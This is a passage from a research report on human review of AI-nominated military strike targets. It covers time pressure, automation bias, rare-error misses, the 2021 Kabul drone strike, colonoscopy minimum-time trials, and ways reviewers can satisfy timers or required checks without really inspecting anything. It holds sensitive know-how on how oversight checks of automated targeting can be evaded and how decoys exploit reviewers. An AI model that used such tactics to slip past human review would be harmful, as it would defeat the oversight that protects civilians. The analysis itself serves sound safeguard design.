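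Other trials also found that people relied more on automation under time pressure. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of computer-assisted pathology, a measure of agreement with the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale of 0 to 1 when time was short. Average confidence hardly changed, at 3.65 and 3.63 out of 5, so it would not have alerted participants to the change. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people accepted or rejected software's choice of uncrewed vehicle for a mission. They noticed fewer of the software's errors when they had 12 seconds instead of 25, according to *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025).

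*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) likewise found that short deadlines increased reliance on the AI and reduced accuracy. Participants threatened with losing money spent 40 per cent longer on their first decision and 10 per cent longer considering the AI's advice than an unpressured group, but their accuracy also fell.

### When haste did not increase reliance

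Less time does not always make people rely more on an automatic aid. In the luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues, people with 5 seconds relied on the aid no more than people with 10. The aid was right 85 per cent of the time and people working alone were right 88 per cent, so participants had little reason to rely on it. Rieger and colleagues also note that earlier experiments used much tighter deadlines.

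The most relevant exception is an experiment at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, in which Salatino and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers to play drone operators. Participants had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch each strike, with or without an AI recommendation. The shorter limit made no measurable difference to how often they attacked. They felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had less time, and less responsible again when the AI advised them. *Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint on a similar experiment, reports that the AI was sometimes obviously wrong. Participants followed more wrong recommendations when the AI advised them, but the short deadline did not increase the number further.

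This result is reassuring only about how well people weigh the facts they are given. The scenarios told participants what was at stake, including the risk to civilians and allied troops, and participants did not have to check whether that information was true. Four seconds may be enough time to refuse a strike that a summary describes as likely to kill a hundred civilians, but not enough to discover that the summary has left the civilians out.

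Training might also protect reviewers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets to identify a military target, showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The study did not vary how much time people had, so it doesn't show whether cadets would keep this advantage in a hurry.

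The order in which people see the advice seems to matter more consistently. Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave luggage screeners 4.5 or 9 seconds. When the aid's answer came first, the shorter limit made them less accurate with or without the aid. When they inspected the image before seeing the answer, the shorter limit reduced accuracy only for those without an aid. Under the timer, Swaroop's participants followed poor advice 44 per cent of the time if they had to answer first, compared with 59 per cent otherwise, but they took 55 seconds instead of 41. For target review, this would mean showing the image without its coloured box and asking the reviewer what the object is before showing the software's label.

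People often fail to get the full benefit of a good decision aid. In a simulated medical search in Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, a highly reliable program cancelled out the harm from time pressure, but people searched less when they had it, and person and program together were always less sensitive than the program alone. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 16 people, mostly students, matched missiles to missions with optional software support and had 90 seconds to replan after a late change of orders. Time pressure doubled the odds that they used the software but did not measurably change their performance, and several said afterwards that they had been too rushed to think of using it. The software never broke the firm rules of the task, so the experiment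 can't show how participants would have handled dangerous advice.

Time pressure can create habits that persist after the pressure ends. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off every five minutes. Once people had worked under the timer, they kept working fast when it was off. If a commander gives reviewers more time after a frantic week, they may not use it.

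### Which checks fit into the time?

People can also spend the time on checks that cannot expose the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote computer code. They readily caught defects that made a test fail, but often missed defects that caused no visible failure because their general checks did not touch the faulty part. They felt highly confident even when they missed these defects. In separate interviews, regular AI users said that when rushed, they cared more about finishing than about understanding the result.

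The list below estimates what a target reviewer could check in a given time, working through the steps in order. It draws on the American manuals and on the factors that officers weighed in designing the scenarios for *Split-Second Decisions*, such as the target's importance, civilian deaths, damage to infrastructure and allied losses. The time for each step is an assumption, because no published source times these steps. Twenty and 45 seconds are the paces that an Israeli and an American officer described, although Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of Israeli reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

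| Check | Assumed time | Done in 20 s? | Done in 45 s? | Done in 2 min? | Done in 10 min? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the label, location and reason for the nomination | 10 s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open the source image and compare it with the label | 30 s | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Find the dates of the image and the latest intelligence | 15 s | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Consult the no-strike list for that location | 15 s | No | No | Yes | Yes |
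| Look for civilians in and around the image | 45 s | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compare with a second, independent source | 2 min | No | No | No | Yes |
| Weigh the target's importance against the expected harm | 2 min | No | No | No | Yes |
| Search for contrary records outside the target database | 3 min | No | No | No | Yes |
| Order a new image, or watch who comes and goes | 30 min or more | No | No | No | No |

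The first five checks take 115 seconds and the first eight take just under nine minutes. In practice, several people may share the checks, and the Israeli officer's 20 seconds covered only the target's identity. The table does not establish a minimum time for a lawful review.

Thirty seconds may well be too little time to examine the image. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training*, two groups of readers took a median of 86 and 115 seconds to read a shortened MRI scan. If a drone image took 86 seconds, a reviewer with two minutes would have 34 seconds left for everything else, including consulting the no-strike list and looking for civilians.

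With separate checks like these, accuracy rises in steps as reviewers get more time. In a case like Minab, where the image was outdated and an analyst's note was overlooked, a reviewer with 45 seconds would run out of time 10 seconds before finding the image's date. Once the date had raised a doubt, several more minutes might not improve accuracy until the reviewer searched outside the database and found the note.

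Software could look up the dates and the no-strike list before the reviewer opens the case. A reviewer with 45 seconds would then have the results of four checks instead of two, as long as nobody could dismiss the warnings the way commanders reportedly did before the Minab strike.

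## Would a rested reviewer with enough time catch a deliberate deception?

Looking up dates and no-strike lists automatically would save a reviewer time, but it would not guarantee that anyone noticed a deception. To catch a wrong nomination, a reviewer needs access to evidence of the error, has to look at that evidence and then has to reject the nomination because of it. Leaving aside lucky rejections, the catch rate is therefore a product:

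catch rate = *a* × *l* × *r*

Here *a* is the share of wrong nominations for which the reviewer can access evidence of the error. *l* is the share of those nominations for which the reviewer looks at the evidence, and *r* is the share the reviewer rejects after looking at it.

If *a*, *l* and *r* are 70, 80 and 90 per cent, the catch rate is about 50 per cent. If a longer review made the reviewer look every time, the catch rate would rise to 63 per cent. A new source that raised *a* to 90 per cent would instead bring it to 65 per cent. These figures are invented. Rest and time mainly raise *l*, the share of cases in which the reviewer looks. They may raise *r* a little, because some evidence takes thought to understand, but they raise *a* only if someone uses the time to get new evidence.

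### Why people miss rare errors

Even when evidence of an error is on the screen, people are more likely to miss it if errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this prevalence effect in 2005 by asking volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the same effect with letters, road hazards and medical images.

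Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in normal work and 12 per cent in the session. This is compatible with the steady catch rate in English screening, because a rate can hold steady for two hours and still be lower than it would be if cancers were common.

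The rarity of each kind of error also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A target reviewer who regularly catches mislabelled buses may therefore still miss a kind of decoy that rarely appears.

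Some of this reluctance to report rare signals is a reasonable response to the odds. If a fraction *p* of nominations are wrong, and approving a wrong one is *k* times as bad as rejecting a valid one, the criterion that does the least total harm is

*c* = [ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) − ln *k*] / *d′*.

The table gives the catch rates that follow for the reviewer used in earlier examples, with a *d′* of 2.5.

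| Share of nominations that are wrong | Catch rate if both mistakes count equally | Catch rate if a wrong approval counts ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 99% |
| 10% | 64% | 90% |
| 1% | 28% | 63% |

When 1 per cent of nominations are wrong, a reviewer judged only on total mistakes would do best by approving 72 per cent of the wrong ones. Commanders can lower that share by making clear how much worse it is to hit a wrong target than to lose a valid one.

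More accurate software still saves lives. If the miss rates from the 2005 experiment carried over, a reviewer would approve 16 wrong targets in a queue of 1,000 that contained 100 errors, and three in a queue of the same size that contained ten. But each error in the second queue, including each decoy, would be almost twice as likely to get through. An opponent who adds a few good decoys to an otherwise accurate queue benefits from the reviewer's confidence in the software.

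Whether more time per case would solve this depends on why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, summarise eye-tracking studies in which people often never looked directly at the rare target, and were more likely to dismiss it when they did. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that 24 to 36 per cent of missed targets in mammography were in parts of the image that the radiologist had not searched. A longer search could reveal those. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that many laboratory misses are hasty key presses that people correct if they have the chance. That would support letting a reviewer withdraw an approval before anyone fires.

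Dewis and colleagues offer a newer explanation, mind wandering. They had 60 people search 1,420 displays each, and after a quarter of the searches asked whether they had been thinking about something else. Mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect in the majority of their analyses. The result relies on self-reports from an online task, but if it holds, breaks may help more than longer reviews, because reviewers' minds can wander just as easily when they have more time.

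In the laboratory, forcing people to slow down has not been enough to stop them missing rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies in 2007, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only brief periods when targets were common and searchers got feedback helped, and these also produced more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem also persisted when a system tracked people's eyes and told them which areas they had not looked at. The paper's own remedy, planting test targets among the real ones, worked mainly for targets that resembled the planted ones, which limits its value against a new deception.

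### Why reliable software gets less checking

People also check less when they trust whatever produced the nomination, a tendency psychologists call *complacency*. Suppose a two-minute check exposes every error. A reviewer will find an error about every 20 minutes if one nomination in ten is wrong, but only about every 33 hours if one in a thousand is. Most of that checking seems wasted, so a reviewer under pressure will be tempted to skip it.

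*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises earlier research in which operators checked an automated system less as its failure rate dropped. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in Kahn and colleagues' West Point study, found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently highly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people who supervise AI agents stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also argue that long use of automation erodes the skills needed for supervision, so a reviewer may become less able, as well as less inclined, to check over time.

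Complacency and automation bias overlap, but they can cause a review to fail at different points. A complacent reviewer never opens the source image. Another may open it, see that the "launcher" has no launch rail and approve the target anyway because the software is usually right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes the second failure in its definition of automation bias, which covers people who favour a system's suggestion despite contradictory information. More time might help the complacent reviewer, but the other has already seen the evidence and needs a reason to trust it over the software.

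### Experiments with wrong advice about targets

In an experiment reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), people had unlimited time and still deferred to random advice. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking the people at each place as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol for as long as the participant wanted. Participants identified the people there, heard a robot agree or disagree, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot's answers were random.

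When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67 per cent in an online one with 423. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online. People who changed their answer had been less confident in it than people who kept theirs.

The experiment shows that more time helps little without evidence. Participants could not have settled the question by looking at the image for longer, because the symbol they needed was gone. They were unsure of their memory, so it was reasonable to listen to a robot that seemed competent. Their mistake was to assume that it had better information than they did, and they got no feedback that could have corrected this. Target reviewers often lack feedback too. However, the participants were students and members of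 the public, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not resemble real military procedures.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people respond to advice they can check for themselves. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After AI advice, the chance of switching was about 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. People seem to trust AI more when they know a little about it and to become more selective when they know a lot. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, a switch could be a good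 decision, so these figures measure reliance rather than error.

Kahn and colleagues later repeated the experiment with West Point cadets and distinguished switches to a correct answer from switches to a wrong one. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for similar members of the public. Both groups made the opposite error far more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. Giving weight to testing is sensible if it covered the situation at hand, but an opponent will look for situations that it did not cover.

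The researchers left the harder rounds out of this comparison because one of the aircraft's three identifying features was completely hidden, so nobody could verify the advice. The cadets' good result therefore applies only to errors they could see. The cadets also gave their own answer before they received any advice, whereas a reviewer normally sees the software's label as soon as they open a nomination.

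Other evidence also suggests that expertise helps. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on their own kind of work, while many of the nine used paid online workers with little reason to try hard. In a military field study, *Robots in the moral loop*, no participant reported blindly following a robot's ethical advice. However, people are bad at noticing their own biases, and it is easier to distrust a machine's ethical advice than its identification of a truck.

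Even so, professional readers can adopt a good program's mistakes. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, a standard measure of accuracy rose from 69 to 90 per cent when readers had help from an AI. But when the AI missed an abnormality, readers followed the AI 70 per cent of the time. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, the kind a sensible system would pass to a person. The model was wrong on 76 of them, and people who saw its suggestions adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. A force that sends only doubtful nominations for careful review could have the same problem.

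Better displays have not clearly solved the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface that showed an AI agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

### Eight hours of watching in Kabul

A drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows that hours of observation can fail to correct an error. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. American forces expected another attack and had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. They followed one for about eight hours and then destroyed it with a missile in the courtyard of a house. The strike killed ten civilians, including seven children and the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation.

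The case is evidence only about whether long observation corrects a mistaken identification, because people, not software, picked out the car and nobody is known to have tried to deceive the Americans.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the U.S. Air Force's inspector general, led the official review and presented its findings that November. He found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, combined with breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new facts as support for what one already believes. Ahmadi drove colleagues around the city and loaded containers into the car, which looked like preparation for an attack to people who believed they were watching a bomber. Reporters at The New York Times later concluded that the containers held water.

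Several more hours of the same video could not have revealed what was in the containers or who employed Ahmadi. Someone would have had to consult another source, such as the aid organisation. A few more minutes might have helped establish whether civilians were present. The review found that a child was visible in the footage about two minutes before the launch. Nobody acted on this, though Said explained that a viewer had to be looking for the child.

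The long watch may even have made people surer of the mistake. In the evidence-accumulation model, more time helps only if *v*, the average drift of the evidence, is positive, meaning that it points towards the right answer. If the reviewer consistently misreads the screen, *v* is negative and more time makes a wrong answer more likely. With the numbers used earlier but the sign of *v* reversed, the chance of catching the error falls from 31 per cent after 20 seconds to 11 per cent after two minutes.

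The review recommended measures against confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a mission and a reassessment of how staff check for civilians before a strike. Someone who has not spent the day watching the car, and whose job is to argue that it is the wrong one, can help reduce confirmation bias, but giving the same team another hour probably can't.

### Which deceptions can a longer review reveal?

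A skilled deception can make *v* negative, because it is meant to make everything the reviewer sees support the wrong conclusion. In that case, whether more time helps depends on where the contrary evidence is.

| Where evidence of the deception exists | Example | What a longer review can do |
|---|---|---|
| In the material the reviewer already has | A dummy launcher whose proportions look wrong in the image | Let the reviewer search the whole image and compare it with a reference |
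| Only in another source | A suspect's phone that a relative is carrying | Leave time to consult the other source, if the reviewer has access and uses it |
| In no source available at the time | A false report that all the available records support | Nothing, unless new evidence arrives during the wait |

More review time helps most when a decoy is crude. Access to the raw image also helps, because a summary or a low-resolution crop may leave out the decoy's flaw. But the reviewer has to know what a real launcher looks like and be willing to believe that the software is wrong.

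When the evidence is in another source, catching the deception depends on whether the reviewer consults that source, not on how long the review lasts, as with the voice checks in Gaza. The sources also have to be independent. If an opponent has an even chance of fooling each of two independent sources, the chance of fooling both is one in four. If both sources repeat the same informant's report, the chance is one in two, although the reviewer sees two confirmations. The repeated reviews of the Minab school apparently had the same weakness.

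If a force handed the cross-checking to software agents, they could also overlook contrary evidence. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents on ordinary computer tasks. In 72 per cent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model labelled the runs, so the exact percentages depend on its judgement. Wang and colleagues concluded that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught many of the errors, which is similar to the argument for a fresh reviewer in Kabul.

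If no available source could expose the deception, a careful review will end in the same approval as a careless one. Waiting can change the outcome if it brings in new evidence. Analysts who watch a dummy vehicle for several days, for instance, may notice behaviour that does not fit a real one. That is a reason to delay the strike and keep collecting evidence, rather than to give the reviewer more time with the evidence already available.

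Telling reviewers to be more suspicious has drawbacks. Reviewers who have heard about decoys may reject real launchers, which helps the opponent. The opponent can also use so many cheap decoys that reviewers have no time to examine the convincing ones. If a force cannot wait or find an independent source, it has to decide in advance which targets it is willing to strike on evidence that may be faked, particularly when civilians are likely to be nearby.

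## Do minimum review times work where they have been tried?

A reviewer has to spend time on a nomination's file to find evidence of an error in it. A minimum review time is the simplest rule that requires this, and doctors have tested a very similar rule in colonoscopy. The doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the patient's large bowel, then pulls it back out while inspecting the lining for growths called polyps, especially *adenomas*, which can turn into cancer. The time spent pulling the tube out is the *withdrawal time*.

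Missing an adenoma is like approving a wrong nomination. Nobody knows how many adenomas a patient has, so most studies report a *detection rate* instead of a catch rate. The detection rate is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

### Slower doctors find more

Barclay, Vicari and colleagues (2006), in *Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy*, compared 12 experienced doctors across 2,053 screening examinations at a large group practice. The doctors' average withdrawal times ranged from about 3 to 17 minutes. Experts already considered six minutes the minimum for an adequate inspection. Doctors who averaged six minutes or more found growths, mostly adenomas, in 28.3 per cent of patients, compared with 11.8 per cent for those who averaged less.

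Barclay and colleagues only observed the doctors and did not change how long anyone took, so their study does not show that the faster doctors would find more than twice as much if a rule made them take six minutes. A careful doctor may take longer because washing the lining and looking behind each fold takes time. In a comparison of two doctors described by MDedge, the one who missed fewer adenomas took almost nine minutes on average and the other less than seven. Experts who watched recordings also scored their technique differently, and two extra minutes would not have taught the faster doctor the other's technique.

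Finding a polyp can also lengthen an examination, because removing it takes time. Barclay and colleagues limited this problem by timing examinations in which the doctor removed nothing. Khader, Artoul and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*, show how much it can matter. In 31,780 Israeli examinations, the detection rate rose from 7.7 per cent in the fastest quarter to 36.5 per cent in the slowest. When the researchers instead ranked 107 doctors by the time they spent on examinations that found nothing, the rate rose only from 14.6 per cent in the fastest quarter to 23.6 per cent in the slowest. The gain also shrank beyond about seven minutes.

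Records of target reviews would have the same flaw. A reviewer who notices something odd will probably spend longer on that nomination before rejecting it. Long reviews would then end in rejection more often, even if the extra time had not helped anyone notice an error.

### When doctors have to slow down

In *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time*, Sawhney, Cury and colleagues (2008) tested a minimum time by asking all 42 doctors at one institution to spend at least seven minutes withdrawing the colonoscope. Over 23,910 examinations, compliance rose from 65 per cent to almost 100 per cent. The number of polyps found, initially 48 per 100 examinations, did not measurably increase, either overall or for polyps of any size.

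The high starting compliance left less room for improvement, but a large effect would probably still have been visible. Suppose the gap between hurried and unhurried examinations had been as large as the gap between Barclay's fast and slow doctors. Full compliance should then have raised the count from 48 to about 60 polyps per 100 examinations. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different things, but it suggests that most of Barclay's gap came from differences between the doctors.

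Barclay's practice had a better result with its own rule. According to *NEJM Clinician*, the programme set a target of eight minutes, with two minutes for each segment of the bowel. *Effect of a time-dependent colonoscopic withdrawal protocol on adenoma detection* (2008) reports that the doctors also used specific inspection techniques, and that the share of patients found to have growths rose from 23.5 to 34.7 per cent. Doctors who still averaged less than eight minutes found growths in 23.3 per cent of patients, almost the same as the whole group's earlier rate. However, the practice had no comparison group, and time and technique changed together, so the study can't show which helped.

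Randomised trials give stronger evidence that extra time itself can help. *Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate* (2020) randomly assigned 1,027 patients to have the colonoscope withdrawn over six or nine minutes, with doctors using a timer to adjust their speed. Doctors found adenomas in 27.1 per cent of the six-minute group and 36.6 per cent of the nine-minute group. Among less experienced doctors, the rates were 23.5 and 36.8 per cent. Overall, the longer withdrawal required about half an hour of extra inspection for each additional patient found to have an adenoma.

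Zhao, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Reduced Adenoma Miss Rate With 9-Minute vs 6-Minute Withdrawal Times*, had doctors examine the colon of each of 733 people twice, using the second pass to find what the first had missed. Six-minute first passes missed 36.6 per cent of the adenomas found, and nine-minute first passes missed 14.5 per cent. This exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a more thorough nine-minute search followed each six-minute first pass, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

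These trials do not contradict Sawhney's result, because they compared nine minutes with six, and in the first trial the timer paced the whole examination. Sawhney's doctors only had to reach a total time. *Effect of an artificial intelligence-based quality improvement system* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains that a doctor can do that without inspecting everything properly, by pulling the camera quickly through the far part of the bowel and then lingering near the end.

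Two American medical societies raised their recommended minimum average withdrawal time from six to eight minutes in 2024, as Rex (2024) explains in *ASGE/ACG Quality Task Force Updates Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy*. The average is taken over a doctor's normal examinations, so a single examination can be shorter. Schoenfeld (2024), in *Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy*, attributes the change partly to randomised trials, but notes that withdrawal time is not one of the societies' priority measures. They give priority to the detection rate, which should be at least 35 per cent. In Khader's study, only 20 of the 107 doctors averaged eight minutes.

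An armed force that copied this approach would give more weight to how often its reviewers catch errors in test nominations than to how long they take. It should also expect extra time to help less than it did in the colonoscopy trials. When a doctor hurries, parts of the bowel may never appear on the screen, so slowing down almost automatically exposes more evidence. A target image stays on the screen however fast the reviewer works, and the file may not contain the evidence of an error.

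### Enforced delays with AI advice

Experiments on AI advice are closer to target review, because the person starts with an answer that may be wrong. A delay can come before the advice, so that people think for themselves first, or after it, so that they have time to doubt it. Park and colleagues tried the first kind in 2019 by making people wait for an algorithm's prediction. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites earlier work of this kind as evidence that a slow algorithm can make its users more accurate, and its own experiment included a delay.

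The study's 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think. The first showed a 30-second message claiming that the AI was processing the image. The second hid the suggestion until the participant clicked a button, and the third required an answer before showing the suggestion.

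When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion chose the wrong ingredient it proposed 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent across the three other designs. In these cases, people chose correctly 8 per cent of the time with immediate advice, 27 per cent with the other designs and 49 per cent with no AI. Across all cases, including those where the AI was right, the three designs did not measurably improve accuracy over immediate advice.

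The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no separate estimate for the 30-second wait. Participants were also led to believe that the computer was working during the wait. People who believe this may use the time to form their own view, while a reviewer who knows that the delay is artificial may resent it instead.

Participants rated the three designs as more complex than immediate advice, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. They also rated the designs slightly lower on trust and preference, but these differences could be due to chance. The more people liked and trusted the system, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. Reviewers' satisfaction may therefore be a poor guide to whether a safeguard works. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 nominations would add more than eight hours of work.

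Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested the effect of making people wait after an AI's advice had appeared. They trained 47 people to predict whether a pupil would pass a class, using the pupil's background and school record. Participants then saw 36 cases, each with an AI's prediction, and could not move on until 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds had passed. In eight of the cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction to give participants a reason to disagree.

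Participants disagreed with these false predictions 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. They disagreed with the unaltered predictions about 10 per cent of the time at every setting, so extra time did not make them more likely to disagree in general. If the result carried over to 1,000 nominations with 100 errors, reviewers who spent an extra 15 seconds on each would work about four hours longer and catch 19 more errors.

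That estimate is very uncertain, because the plausible improvement from the extra 15 seconds ranges from about 2 to 27 percentage points. The allotted time apparently also served as a deadline, so some of the improvement may have come from giving people enough time, which a commander could do without forcing anyone to wait.

In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave people 25 seconds when the AI had low confidence in its prediction and 10 seconds otherwise. Overall performance was roughly the same as under other time allocations, but when people could see the AI's confidence, they became better at rejecting predictions that were both wrong and low-confidence. This scheme would be risky against deliberate deception, because a good decoy produces a high-confidence prediction, which would receive the shorter review.

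Recent advice still favours slowing people down. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers deliberately add points of friction to AI agents so that the people supervising them keep thinking critically. Their position paper does not test how much friction helps.

### How to satisfy a timer without inspecting anything

The easiest way for a reviewer to comply with a minimum review time is to decide early and wait. Rastogi's participants could earn a bonus for accuracy and had nothing else to do in the task, yet only 15 of the 47 said they frequently used all the time available, and another 24 said they did so occasionally. A reviewer with a long queue has more reason than they did to stop thinking once an answer seems good enough.

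If the software allows it, a reviewer can also open several nominations at once and let their timers run together, and the log would still show the full minimum time for each. With a minimum of *m* seconds and *n* nominations open, the reviewer need spend only *m*/*n* seconds on each. Under a five-minute minimum, a reviewer who keeps 15 nominations open can approve one every 20 seconds, the pace that the Israeli officer described.

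A reviewer might also spend the minimum time on other work, such as answering messages, writing a report or taking a call, much as Hart's participants turned to other things while they waited. Some of that work may be useful, and a commander under pressure might even encourage it, but the nomination would still go unexamined.

A rule that sets an average review time is even easier to evade. Reviewers could spend 20 seconds on half the nominations and nine minutes and 40 seconds on the other half, and still average five minutes. If the difficult cases got the short reviews, the rule would have achieved very little.

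Software can close some of these loopholes by allowing only one open nomination at a time, stopping the clock when the reviewer switches to another window, and applying the minimum to every approval. But a reviewer could still stare at the right window while thinking about something else. Sawhney's result suggests that a force could reach almost perfect compliance and catch no more errors than before.

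### Timers compared with required actions

The alternative is to require something that a reviewer can do only by engaging with the evidence. A colonoscopy trial offers some support for this. Yao and colleagues randomly assigned 1,076 patients to four groups. In one group, doctors watched a live display that warned them when they were withdrawing the camera too fast. The detection rate was 24.5 per cent with the display and 14.8 per cent with neither the display nor software that pointed out polyps. Inspection time was almost the same, at about nine and a half minutes, but doctors with the display spent less of that time moving too fast. They knew when they had the display and may have tried harder, so steadier speed may not explain all of the gain.

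Looking again can also help. In a study reported by The Hospitalist, doctors found more adenomas when they inserted the tube a second time into the last part of the bowel, even after the researchers adjusted for the additional time. In an interview on ReachMD's *Quality Indicators*, the gastroenterologist Aasma Shaukat said of withdrawing the tube that "it's not really the time that's crucial; it's what we do in that time". Good technique, according to Shaukat, includes washing the bowel, looking behind its folds and taking a second look at its right side.

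For AI advice, the best-supported action is to answer before seeing the software's suggestion. This made the hurried participants in Swaroop's experiment less likely to follow poor advice, though they took longer. In Buçinca's experiment, however, requiring an answer first did not clearly do better than the 30-second wait. It is therefore plausible, but not firmly established, that actions work better than timers, and much of the support comes from a medical procedure in which the evidence moves past a camera.

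Reviewers can also go through the motions of a required action, as the following examples show.

| Required action | What it adds to a timer | How a reviewer could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Open the source image | Puts the evidence on the screen | Open it and look away |
| Identify the object before seeing the software's label | Produces a judgement that the label has not influenced | Guess, then change the answer to match the label |
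| Enter the date of the latest image | Draws attention to old evidence | Copy the date without considering whether it is too old |
| Write a reason for approval | Gives a colleague something specific to challenge | Paste the same sentence every time |
| Consult an independent source | Can expose an error that the file does not reveal | Choose a source that repeats the first one |

A rule that reviewers must open the source image is easy to enforce, but the software can confirm only that the image appeared on the screen. Similarly, the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) advises doctors performing a colonoscopy to photograph landmarks at the far end of the bowel. The photographs show that the doctor reached that point, but not that the doctor inspected the lining while withdrawing the scope.

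None of these experiments tested requiring reviewers to write down a reason. The value of doing so probably depends on the question. A reviewer asked "Why is this a valid target?" may just repeat the software's case, whereas one asked "What would this look like if it were an ordinary truck?" has to consider the alternative. A reviewer could also mark the launch rail on the image, which would be hard to do if the truck had none. If the nomination was a planted test, software could check the mark against the known answer.

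Each required action also takes time, so a long list can make reviewers rush, which the minimum was supposed to prevent. If a reviewer has two minutes and must spend 90 seconds filling in boxes, only 30 seconds remain for examining the target. A force could compare the two approaches by randomly assigning reviewers to either a bare timer or a few required actions that take about as long. Test nominations in both queues would show which worked better.

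## Do limits on caseload and screen time work where they have been tried?

A reviewer who obeys a minimum review time for each case can still work for ten hours without a break. Some professions instead limit total work or time without a break. American law caps the number of cervical smears a technician may examine in a day, and European law limits how long an airport screener may look at X-rays without a pause. Air traffic controllers work limited hours, and military researchers have tried to work out how many missiles or aircraft one person can supervise.

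### A hundred slides a day

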